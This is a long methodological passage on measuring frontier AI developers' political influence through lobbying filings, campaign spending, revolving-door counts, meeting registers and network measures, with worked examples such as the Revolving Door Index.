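A total for frontier developers should leave out Nvidia, which supplies chips and isn't usually defined as a frontier developer. This reduces the third-quarter sum to $3.64 million for Anthropic and OpenAI. No entry in Nvidia's first-quarter filing is plainly about the safety of AI models, either. The filing names three bills on chip exports and related controls, and elsewhere mentions AI alongside energy, competition policy and defence.

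Even a company that works almost entirely on AI lobbies on many issues besides safety. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven issue codes, including computers, science, defence and health care, but none for AI safety. The report has 76 entries under these codes, but only 25 are distinct because Anthropic repeated the same text under several codes. The entries range from chip exports and data centre energy supply to a bill on workforce transparency.

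Suppose an analyst divides the quarter's $1.97 million evenly among the 25 subjects. On a narrow reading, two of them concern safety rules, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", which gives about $160,000. A broader reading might add the entry on reliability and cybersecurity, two bills on children's safety, two on military AI, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on national-security safeguards. That makes nine subjects and about $710,000. The second estimate is more than four times the first, though both use the same data, so anyone who publishes such a figure should also publish how they classified the subjects.

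Congress.wiki divides the amount in each filing evenly across the issues listed, so its figure for each issue is also a guess. Anthropic may have devoted half its lobbying in a quarter to one bill and very little to another. The even split is a reasonable convention for a database, but it doesn't show what anyone spent on AI safety.

Searching the text of filings for "artificial intelligence" catches too much. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* searched House filings this way and found more than 3,500 people who had lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. This count treats someone who mentioned AI once the same as someone who worked on nothing else. In the third quarter of 2023, the organisations that listed AI already included Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The pensioners' group AARP listed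 AI-related age discrimination in hiring.

Totals for "AI lobbying" also include both the industry and its opponents. Bloomberg Government puts AI-related lobbying income at almost $130 million in 2025, and notes that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. An analyst measuring developers' resources has to start with a list of companies, then classify the subjects they lobbied on, because a list of filings that mention AI will include many groups that want the developers restrained.

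### What the European register adds

The EU Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Organisations register if they want certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners. They report their estimated annual lobbying spending as a band, so the register has no quarterly figures and no exact sum to compare with the US figure. A company can increase its spending without changing bands, or move up a band after only a small increase.

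The register is more informative in other ways. Organisations state how many people work on lobbying and what share of their time it takes, and they name the EU laws and proposals they follow. The definition of lobbying is wider than the American one and includes position papers and public campaigns. Consultancies list their clients and give the income from each as a range, so adding that income to the clients' costs would again count the same money twice. As in Washington, organisations don't have to divide their total by subject, so a range for Google's whole European operation doesn't show how much went on the AI Act and how much on competition cases.

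Converting euros to dollars doesn't make the two records comparable, because their definitions differ. It is safer to compare each company's spending over time within one system, or to use the register to see which companies were active on a particular law.

### Campaign money

Lobbying reports leave out election spending, which in AI now exceeds spending on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports a donation to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who support safety rules. That donation is about three and a half times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

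Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side, supports lighter regulation and planned to spend $125 million in 2026. A super PAC is a committee that may raise unlimited sums as long as it spends them independently of candidates. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among Leading the Future's backers. The super PAC works through one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission, alongside a non-profit called Build American AI. An analyst who searches only for "Leading the Future" will miss what these affiliates spend.

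Meta has concentrated on state elections. In 2025 it put about $20 million into a committee for California and about $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in other states. Researchers have to look for such money in state and tax records as well as in federal election filings. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) counted more than $190 million that leading technology figures and companies had put into super PACs by April 2026, but that total also includes spending on social media companies' concerns.

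Some donors are individuals rather than companies. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a committee that supports President Trump, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Counting this as OpenAI's money would assume that he gave it for the company's sake, but leaving it out would ignore a gift many times larger than OpenAI's lobbying budget, so it makes sense to report it on a separate line. AnthroPAC, which Anthropic formed in April 2026, raises the same problem on a smaller scale because employees fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

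In late October 2026, most of the races this spending targeted were still undecided, with the midterm elections due on 3 November. The results will be hard to interpret. A committee can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and one that enters only close races may lose half of them and still have had an effect. The spending may also influence legislators without deciding any election. In late 2025 Think Big spent $118,350 against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Other legislators could see that sponsoring such a bill might draw similar spending against them. If that deterred some of them, the election results will not show it.

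### Whether spending predicts outcomes

Political scientists have tested the link between money and policy on far larger samples than are available for AI. The best-known study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They randomly selected 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side" and found only a very weak link between a side's resources and the outcome. On most issues policy did not change, and defenders of existing policy had a large advantage.

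It helps to explain the result that wealthy groups often face other wealthy groups, and that each side usually has both rich and poor members, so sides differ less in wealth than individual organisations do. Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that existing policy already reflects past imbalances of power. An industry that won thirty years ago now needs only to prevent change, and its current spending will have little to do with its success.

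Later work has found more influence by asking different questions. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that business groups' positions helped predict which were adopted, even after controlling for the preferences of average and affluent citizens. But it recorded which groups took a side, not how much each spent. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons, 2009) did use spending, and found that companies that lobbied more paid lower effective tax rates the following year. A tax break can go to a single company without much opposition, unlike most of the contested issues in Baumgartner's sample.

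Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) suggests how both sets of findings could be true. She estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on the probability that Congress would enact an energy policy, but that companies still earned an average return of more than 130% because the policies were worth so much to them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a delay to an AI law is worth $200 million to a developer, and $2 million of lobbying makes the delay three percentage points more likely. The expected gain from the lobbying is then $6 million.

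An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect in AI policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53% at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need more than 4,000 comparable decisions with lobbying and as many without. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. Detecting an effect by comparing companies is even harder. For the same 80% chance, a study with 98 independent cases would need a correlation of about 0.28, while a study with six companies would need one of around 0.92.

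A match between spending and policy is easier to find than evidence of influence. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that recent changes in national AI policy, including a December 2025 executive order that aims to limit state AI laws, matched the interests of the largest spenders, but this doesn't show that their spending caused the changes.

### What a rise in spending can mean

Spending is a poor sign of influence partly because companies spend more when they are in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying budget grew during 2026 as its relations with the government worsened, so the increase is not good evidence that its influence was growing. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports record lobbying spending in the first quarter, when the company was in dispute with the Pentagon, and its filing lists military procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable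 use. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline. The company listed only Congress and the White House as contacts in the first quarter, but added the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second.

Lobbying spending can also help prevent a rule. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning support for the industry. If a bill is never introduced, there is no vote to compare with the spending. A bill's presence on a lobbying report also doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed its provisions (Exame, 2026).

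Federal lobbying totals leave out much political work. The accounting method that Anthropic uses excludes lobbying in Sacramento for Senate Bill 53, so a researcher has to search California's records for it. Federal totals also omit research grants to universities and think tanks, unless the grants pay for lobbying, and much of the work of policy staff who write papers or speak at conferences. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy, and Axios reported that the group did not plan to lobby. Its activities can greatly affect a safety standard without increasing anyone's reported lobbying spending. Some Nvidia investors have requested an annual report on the company's direct and indirect lobbying payments, in a 2026 shareholder resolution on the website of ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors.

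The largest companies' totals include too much lobbying unrelated to AI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company. Meta had already spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023, when privacy, children's safety and competition were all before Congress. Its total would probably be large even if it had never trained an AI model. Anthropic's smaller budget is probably a better measure of lobbying on AI policy, though not necessarily on safety.

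The trend also depends on which companies are included. Combined spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI rose by 31% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Without Nvidia the rise is 15%, and without Anthropic it is 50%.

Researchers can still find cases worth tracing by looking for bills or agencies that appear in a company's filings for the first time. According to UA.News, OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for companies that share information. If a later bill grants that protection, researchers can start tracing it from the date of the filing.

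## Counting staff movement between government and developers

US lobbying reports list the earlier government posts of a company's lobbyists but leave out former officials who work for the company as advisers, salespeople or directors. To count them, a researcher has to compile a separate list. This list records the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the firms that government regulates. It measures access, because a former official may know whom to call and how an agency works.

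### Compiling the list

The economists Elise Brezis and Joël Cariolle have published unusually detailed rules for such a count. Brezis and Cariolle, in *Financial Sector Regulation and the Revolving Door in US Commercial Banks*, applied them to the five largest US commercial banks by revenue. A researcher could adapt their procedure to AI developers as follows:

1. Decide which posts and jobs count. Brezis and Cariolle mostly counted federal posts and left out state, local and foreign ones. They credited the staff of acquired banks to the acquirer, so a former Merrill Lynch employee counts towards Bank of America.
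2. Record the direction of each move, from government to firm or from firm to government.
3. Record the agency and the person's seniority. Brezis and Cariolle wrote out a list of "influential" posts, such as ambassador or member of Congress, and treated all others as less influential.
4. Record when the person left one job and started the other.
5. Confirm each career in a second source. For an earlier study, Brezis and Cariolle, in *Measuring conflicts of interest*, took 29 names at Citigroup from the website OpenSecrets and dropped three that they couldn't confirm elsewhere.
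6. Count people and moves separately, because one person can move several times.
7. Choose a denominator.

Brezis and Cariolle counted 299 moves by 236 people at the five banks. They recorded one move in each direction when someone went from a bank to an agency and back to the same bank, or from an agency to a bank and back to the same agency. They then deliberately added a third entry for the round trip, which they expected to be worth more to the bank. There were 19 of these extra entries, so the actual number of moves was 280.

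The right denominator for a count of former officials depends on the question. Suppose developer A employs 8 former officials among 8,000 staff, and developer B employs 4 among 1,000. A has twice as many former officials, but B has four times as many per employee. Dividing by headcount is a sensible way to test whether a company hires more officials than its size would explain. To find out whether officials are unusually drawn to AI companies, a researcher needs to know how many senior officials left government in the same period, including those who went to universities, law firms or banks.

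### Expertise or favours

Economists usually give two explanations for this kind of hiring. In the "regulatory schooling" account, firms pay for expertise, because a former regulator understands the rules. In the "quid pro quo" account, the job is a reward for lenient treatment or a means of getting it. Contacts are a third thing that a firm might be buying, and they don't fit neatly into either account, since an official can have useful friends without ever having done the firm a favour. The explanations predict different things:

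| What to observe | If firms pay for expertise | If firms pay for favours or contacts |
|---|---|---|
| An official's decisions before the move | The future employer gets the same treatment as other firms | The future employer gets better treatment |
| Departures to industry when enforcement is intense | More, because knowledge of the rules is worth more | Fewer, because strict officials get fewer offers |
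| A former official's earnings when an old boss leaves office | Little change | A fall |

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tested whether lobbyists' revenue depends on their connections to former bosses. It tracked the client revenue of former congressional staff who had joined lobbying firms, in half-year periods from 1998 to 2008. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost a contact but kept their knowledge of how Congress works. Their revenue immediately fell by 24% relative to that of lobbyists whose former bosses remained in office, and the drop was long-lasting.

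Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated that lobbyists lost about $182,000 a year each when the senator they had worked for left office. This figure doesn't measure lost pay, because they credited the full value of each contract to every lobbyist named on it. A $40,000 contract shared by four people counted as $40,000 for each. The estimate rests on 88 lobbyists. Those whose former bosses had sat on the most powerful committees lost a substantial amount, while those whose bosses had sat on none of them had no detectable loss.

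Clients therefore seem to pay for access as well as expertise, though the study doesn't test whether that access changes legislation. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues left out in-house lobbyists because a company's total lobbying expenses don't show what any one employee contributes. Former officials at AI developers mostly work in-house, so the 24% figure may not apply to them.

The best-known evidence that firms hire regulators for their expertise comes from banking. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators. They measured enforcement in each state and year by counting the most severe actions, such as cease-and-desist orders. When enforcement was intense, more regulators left for the private sector and more people joined the regulators, as the schooling account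 predicts. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left in those periods.

Lucca and colleagues call this test "admittedly naïve to some extent", because it compares total flows and could miss favours between one official and one bank. Lucca worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system they were studying. Schooling may also do harm, because regulators who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to favour complicated ones.

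Patent examiners provide a closer test of favours, because each one makes many similar decisions about named companies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), compared how US examiners treated firms that later hired them with how they treated other applicants. The examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Using later citations to measure quality, Tabakovic and Wollmann also found signs that the agency issued worse patents as a result.

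The patent study comes closest of these designs to measuring influence, because the outcome it measures is a government decision. It would be hard to repeat for AI, because few officials who work on AI safety make hundreds of comparable decisions about individual developers. Someone who drafts a bill, for example, makes one decision that covers every developer.

Evidence that a firm benefits from hiring a former regulator doesn't show why it benefits. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster) found that financial firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced such a hire. Investors might have expected better compliance or better treatment by regulators, and either expectation would raise the price.

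### The Revolving Door Index

In *The Revolving Door Indicator*, Brezis and Cariolle (2014) propose measuring how unevenly former officials are spread across a sector's firms. They argue that a raw count of former officials is a poor measure of harm because it may simply reflect the hiring of skilled people. Their reasoning comes from a model in which officials build up "bureaucratic capital", meaning contacts and inside knowledge, and sell it to firms. A firm gains only if it has more of this capital than its rivals.

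The Revolving Door Index (RDI) for a sector of *N* firms is

RDI = 100 × [√(Σ(rᵢ/R)²) − √(1/N)] / [1 − √(1/N)]

where rᵢ is the number of former and future officials at firm *i* and R is the total for the sector. The index is 0 when all firms have equal numbers and 100 when one firm has everybody. Brezis and Cariolle adapted it from an index of trade concentration. UNCTAD's *Export Market Concentration Index* (2018), which runs from 0 to 1, gives silk a score of 0.75 because China supplies 78% of the world's exports.

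Suppose five developers employ 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 former officials, a total of 20.

| Firm | Officials | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| B | 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| D | 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| E | 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

1. The square root of 0.26 is 0.510.
2. With five firms, the lowest possible value is √(1/5), or 0.447.
3. The difference between the two is 0.063.
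4. The largest possible difference is 1 − 0.447, or 0.553.
5. Dividing 0.063 by 0.553 and multiplying by 100 gives an RDI of 11.3.

Many economists normalise such indices without the square roots, which would give (0.26 − 0.20)/0.80, or 7.5 out of 100. Cracau and Durán Lima (2016), in *On the Normalized Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, compare the two methods and find that they can differ substantially. Brezis and Cariolle's scores match the version with roots. For example, the five banks had 59, 29, 55, 12 and 81 people, which gives the published score of 9.96 with the roots and 6.5 without. Anyone comparing scores from different studies needs to know which version each one used.

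The banks' scores were higher for some groups than for others. The last column below, an additional calculation, shows roughly what the index would average if each person or move had gone to one of the five banks at random, with equal odds.

| Group | Number | RDI | Average RDI by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 236 | 9.96 | under 1 |
| All moves | 299 | 10.79 | under 1 |
| Government to bank | 170 | 7.96 | under 1 |
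| Bank to government | 110 | 16.03 | about 1 |
| Round trips | 19 | 15.73 | about 8 |
| Round trips, influential posts only | 12 | 25.70 | about 12 |

Brezis and Cariolle emphasise the high score for influential people who made round trips, since those moves should be the most valuable. But there were only 12 of them, and such a small number is rarely spread evenly across banks. Random choice would produce a score of at least 25.70 about 7% of the time. The paper reports 20 scores of this kind for the banks, so one or two that high are unsurprising. The overall score of about 10 is much too high to be due to chance, although it might reflect differences in the banks' size or business.

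The same problem would be worse for AI developers. With 20 officials and five firms, random choice alone gives an average RDI between 7 and 8, and a score of 11.3 or more about one time in five. A single person can also change the result. The 2015 paper by Brezis and Cariolle reports a score of 0.560, on a scale of 0 to 1, for people who moved into government from three financial firms. But its table shows 12 people from Goldman Sachs, one from Citigroup and three from Fannie Mae, which gives 0.47. The Fannie Mae total suggests that the "three" should be "two", which would give 0.56.

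A more serious flaw is that the index ignores how many officials a sector has hired. If five developers employ one former official each, the RDI is 0. If they employ 100 each, the sector has 500 former officials instead of five, but the RDI is still 0. The index can also fall as hiring rises. If firm E in the worked example hired two more people, the sector's total would rise from 20 to 22, but the RDI would drop from 11.3 to 7.7.

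This follows from the assumption that officials are useful only for gaining an advantage over rivals. That may be reasonable for public contracts, where one bidder's gain is another's loss, but not for safety rules, where much of what developers want would benefit all of them. The index would be lowest in a sector where every firm had hired many officials to get the same concession.

The choice of firms also affects the score. Brezis and Cariolle (2017), in *The Revolving Door*, extended their data to 20 banks and got a score of 0.231, again on a scale of 0 to 1. They calculated that adding another 20 banks that had hired nobody would raise the score to 0.291, even though no more officials would have moved. Including AI start-ups with no former officials would raise the score in the same way. Cracau and Durán Lima note that one could argue against normalising when there are few items, because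 a small number is itself a sign of concentration.

Brezis and Cariolle also calculated a version that replaces firms with agencies. It measures whether a sector's former officials come from a few agencies or many, so the score can be high even when every firm has hired equally. Moves between the five banks and nine federal agencies scored 14.88, and the Federal Reserve accounted for the most moves. For AI, a high score could help a researcher decide which agency's decisions to examine. It is best to publish the agency version alongside the raw counts, the counts per employee and the score with each firm left out.

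### Former officials at AI companies

The largest recent count in AI comes from the Revolving Door Project, a US watchdog group that opposes giving people from the industry senior posts in a future Democratic administration. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former officials on 3 August. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta.

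Fewer than half of the people on the list work for those three developers. The Revolving Door Project also counted people at chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI. A researcher studying frontier developers should remove most of these people before calculating anything.

The list covers only senior people from the executive branch under President Biden. It leaves out congressional staff, state and foreign officials, and anyone who served only under President Trump. It also leaves out people who moved from AI companies into government. The group writes about some Trump-era figures separately, including Dean Ball and Jacob Helberg, but a list restricted to one administration can't show whether companies prefer officials from one party.

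The compilers searched for former officials at AI companies, so they didn't record how many comparable officials went elsewhere. Their list therefore can't show whether AI companies hired an unusual share of officials. A US administration has roughly 4,000 political appointees at a time, and 100 people would be about 2.5% of that number. This percentage gives only a sense of scale, because the list also includes senior career staff and the appointees changed over four years.

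The published counts also aren't enough to calculate an RDI for the five main developers, because the August article gives no figures for Google or xAI. Meta ranks third with nine, so Google and xAI should have no more than nine each. If both have nine, the RDI is about 6, which is a fairly even spread. If neither has any, the RDI is 30, which is more uneven than any spread Brezis and Cariolle found among their five banks.

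The jobs people held are more informative than the number who moved. According to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI hired Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz from the Commerce Department office that subsidises chip manufacturing, and Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, who had both worked at the Defense Department. Anthropic hired Joel Meyer from Homeland Security, where he set up the department's first AI task force, and Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee from the National Security Council. Meta's hires include Molly Montgomery, a former State Department official who is now a director of public policy.

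Most of these people worked on national security, chips or foreign affairs, and several now handle government sales or security policy. Their contacts could help a company win defence contracts without affecting a safety law. A count meant to measure influence over safety rules should record whether each person worked on those rules in government and whether their new job involves such rules.

It is also unclear how valuable contacts from the Biden administration are while Trump is president. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that connections to a politician lost value when that politician left office. If the same is true here, developers that hired Biden officials in 2025 and 2026 were probably paying mostly for expertise, or for contacts that might become useful later. The Revolving Door Project favours the second explanation, saying the companies are hedging in case Democrats return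 to power. Some contacts keep their value after a change of president because career civil servants and members of Congress stay on.

The count depends heavily on how a move is defined, as three appointments outside the tracker show. Chris Liddell, deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, about five years after he left government. He had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft, so Anthropic had non-political reasons to want him. George Osborne, the British finance minister until 2016, took a senior job at OpenAI more than nine years after leaving the Treasury. Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. A count limited to employees would omit Liddell and probably Sunak, and one limited to moves within two years of leaving office would omit Liddell and Osborne.

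Sunak's case is the most relevant to safety rules, because his government hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. His appointment fits both the schooling account and the favours account. To support the claim of a favour, a researcher would need to find a decision that favoured Anthropic or Microsoft over their rivals, and evidence that the prospect of a job affected it.

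Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, left in 2021 to found a non-profit research group, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. A list of people who moved from developers to government would include him if it covered everyone who had ever worked for a developer, but not if it covered only direct moves.

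### Other reasons for hiring to rise

Christiano's career also illustrates how scarce expertise can produce a revolving door without any exchange of favours. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of them learned at the companies that build such models. A government that refused to hire them would have trouble finding replacements, and a company that wants people who understand official tests will look to a safety institute. If institute staff leave for universities and non-profit laboratories as often as for developers, the moves are weak evidence of a special relationship with industry, although staff who came from a developer may still share its outlook.

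Changes of administration also complicate the count, because political appointees lose their jobs at the same time and the number of former officials at any growing company will jump soon afterwards. Biden's term ended in January 2025, when AI companies were expanding quickly. The Revolving Door Project concedes that the new administration may have pushed out some career officials who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found work outside AI or government relations. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the private sector during booms. A fair comparison would therefore be with the number of officials who joined other fast-growing industries after the same election, or technology companies after earlier ones.

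Cooling-off rules, which restrict what officials may do for a period after leaving government, affect the dates and job titles in a dataset. For example, former British ministers generally may not lobby the government for two years. Someone under such a restriction might take an advisory role first and a policy job later, or work at a think tank in the meantime. A count of policy staff would then show a fall followed by a rise, even if the company had recruited at a steady rate. Recording roles as well as dates makes this distortion easier to spot.

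Brezis and Cariolle studied 20 banks and found that each extra year between a government post and a bank job reduced the chance that the bank was one of the five largest by about half a percentage point. They take this as support for cooling-off periods. The effect wasn't statistically significant when they used years of public service as their measure of bureaucratic capital. The study also compared only people who had joined one of the 20 banks, so it doesn't show whether waiting reduces an official's influence.

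Brezis and Cariolle expect such restrictions to lower the RDI as well, but whether the index falls depends on which firms the restrictions affect. If a new rule halved hiring at every firm in the worked example, the counts would fall from 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 to 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Each firm's share would stay the same, and the index would still be 11.3.

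## Measuring elite connections and access

An executive can have regular contact with an official without either of them changing jobs. They may meet at the ministry, sit on the same advisory council or charity board, or hold stakes in the same company. These ties are also evidence of access, but the records are scattered and some ties are never recorded.

### Advisers who keep their outside interests

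US law lets the government appoint "special government employees", who may work for it for up to 130 days in any 365 and keep their outside jobs. Elon Musk had this status in early 2025 while he controlled xAI. David Sacks had it as the White House's AI adviser until March 2026. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) notes that this was well over 130 days after his appointment, which doesn't by itself show a breach because the limit applies to days worked. A count of job moves could easily miss both men, since neither gave up his business to serve.

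Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) dates the first appointments to 25 March. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. They include Larry Ellison, chairman of Oracle, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has backed OpenAI and xAI. Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI risks, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

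The Revolving Door Project campaigns against these appointees and doesn't define "significant" in that count. A repeatable count would set a minimum holding and separate stakes in frontier developers from stakes in chipmakers or software firms. Even then the figures would be rough, because public disclosure forms give an asset's value as a band, such as $1 million to $5 million. If an adviser holds an amount in that band in a venture fund, and a tenth of the fund is in OpenAI, the adviser's exposure to OpenAI is between $100,000 and $500,000. Many part-time advisers file confidential forms instead of public ones.

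Investments and meetings are also evidence of different things. An official who owns shares in a developer has a reason to favour it even if the company never contacts them. If the official then makes a rule more lenient out of self-interest, that would be a conflict of interest, but not influence by the developer.

### What meeting registers record

The European Commission publishes the date, organisation and subject of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Until the end of 2024, this requirement covered commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general. Since January 2025 it has covered all managers, so the total number of published meetings would have risen that year even if officials had held no extra meetings. Francisco Beneke Avila found that large technology companies met top Commission officials more often in 2025, but his comparison avoids this problem only if he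 counted the same group of officials in both years. Repeat counts can avoid it by choosing one list of officials at the start and using it for every year.

British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' and permanent secretaries' meetings with outside organisations. The lists often describe a meeting's purpose in a single line, such as a discussion of AI, which doesn't show whether it covered safety rules or a new data centre. They also leave out most contact with junior officials. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, who test developers' models, could speak to a company every day without those conversations appearing in the lists.

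In both systems, a meeting with a trade association usually appears under the association's name. Searching only for "OpenAI" or "Google" will miss it, and crediting it to every member will count the same meeting many times. Direct meetings and association meetings are best reported separately.

The United States has no general register of this kind. The Obama White House released its visitor logs, but Trump closed them to the public in April 2017, according to FA Magazine's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price*. For 2025 and 2026, researchers have to rely largely on press reports, company statements and any officials' calendars they can obtain.

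The Revolving Door Project's profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives an idea of what such a search produces. It dates five occasions in 2025 on which he appeared with Trump or senior members of the administration:

- the announcement of the Stargate data-centre project in January;
- an OpenAI policy summit in Washington, also in January, which the interior secretary attended;
- a dinner for donors at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in March;
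- Trump's trip to the Gulf in May;
- a White House gathering of technology executives in September.

None of the five entries mentions a safety rule. The profile also reports that OpenAI worked with the White House on a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily submit models for a cybersecurity evaluation before release. Because the profile gives no date for any meeting about that order, the count leaves out the contact most relevant to safety rules. The count is also only a minimum for Altman, and it can't be used to rank OpenAI against other developers unless someone searches as thoroughly for their meetings.

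### Turning ties into a network

A researcher can combine these records in a network, where each person or organisation is a node and each tie is a link. Fiebelkorn notes that some studies measure a firm's connections by its position in such a network, as well as by how many political ties it has and with whom.

The first step is to write down what counts as a tie and confirm each one. For *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) took 58 ties between financial firms and Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, from a website that maps relationships. They confirmed 52 in annual reports and other sources. Of the other six, two were errors, and they dropped four that involved firms' legal counsel.

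The researcher must next decide whether to keep organisations as nodes. A council with 13 members adds 13 links if it has its own node. If the researcher removes the council and links its members directly, this adds 78 links (13 × 12 / 2), and each member gains 12 contacts, including people they may hardly know.

Seven publicly reported ties make a small example. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Ellison is a co-investor with OpenAI in Stargate. Andreessen, Ellison and Sacks belong to the President's council. Sacks is also an outside participant in the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

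A node's degree is its number of ties. Its betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two others:

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between nodes *s* and *t*, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through *v*, and the sum covers every pair of nodes other than *v*. For example, xAI has one shortest route to the council, through Andreessen, which adds 1 to his score. OpenAI has two, one through Andreessen and one through Ellison, so each man gets 0.5. Andreessen's total across all pairs is 6.5.

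| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Betweenness without the Stargate tie | Betweenness with the dinner added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's council | 3 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Andreessen | 3 | 6.5 | 9 | 5.3 |
| Sacks | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Ellison | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task force | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show the scores if the researcher had overlooked Stargate. Only OpenAI's and Ellison's degrees would change, each falling by one. But Andreessen's betweenness would rise from 6.5 to 9, because he would seem to be OpenAI's only route to the council. A missing record can therefore make someone look more important even when all of that person's own ties are recorded correctly.

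An extra record can change the scores even more. Sacks also attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner in March 2025. If the researcher counts this as a tie between OpenAI and Sacks, OpenAI's betweenness rises from 1 to 4 and the council's falls from 9 to 4. OpenAI would then be as central as the council by this measure, even though the two men may not have spoken at the dinner.

Degree is the safer measure when records are patchy, because a missing tie affects only the scores of the two nodes it joins. Betweenness is worth publishing only alongside the results of removing each tie in turn, and it assumes that information or favours travel by the shortest route. Neither measure distinguishes friendly ties from hostile ones. Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden officials in 2025 annoyed people in the Trump administration who worked on AI, according to The Information's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump,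 Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. If every political contact were counted as an asset, those hires would have raised the company's score.

### Putting a price on connections

A network shows who is connected but not what the connection is worth. Economists have tried to measure the value with event studies, which look at how share prices react when news suddenly makes a connection more or less useful. The method works as follows:

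1. Choose an event and fix the date on which investors learned of it.
2. Estimate how each share normally moves with the market, using an earlier period. The expected return on a given day is α + β × the market's return, where α and β come from that estimate.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the event window, which is the set of days around the news.
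5. Compare connected firms with unconnected ones.

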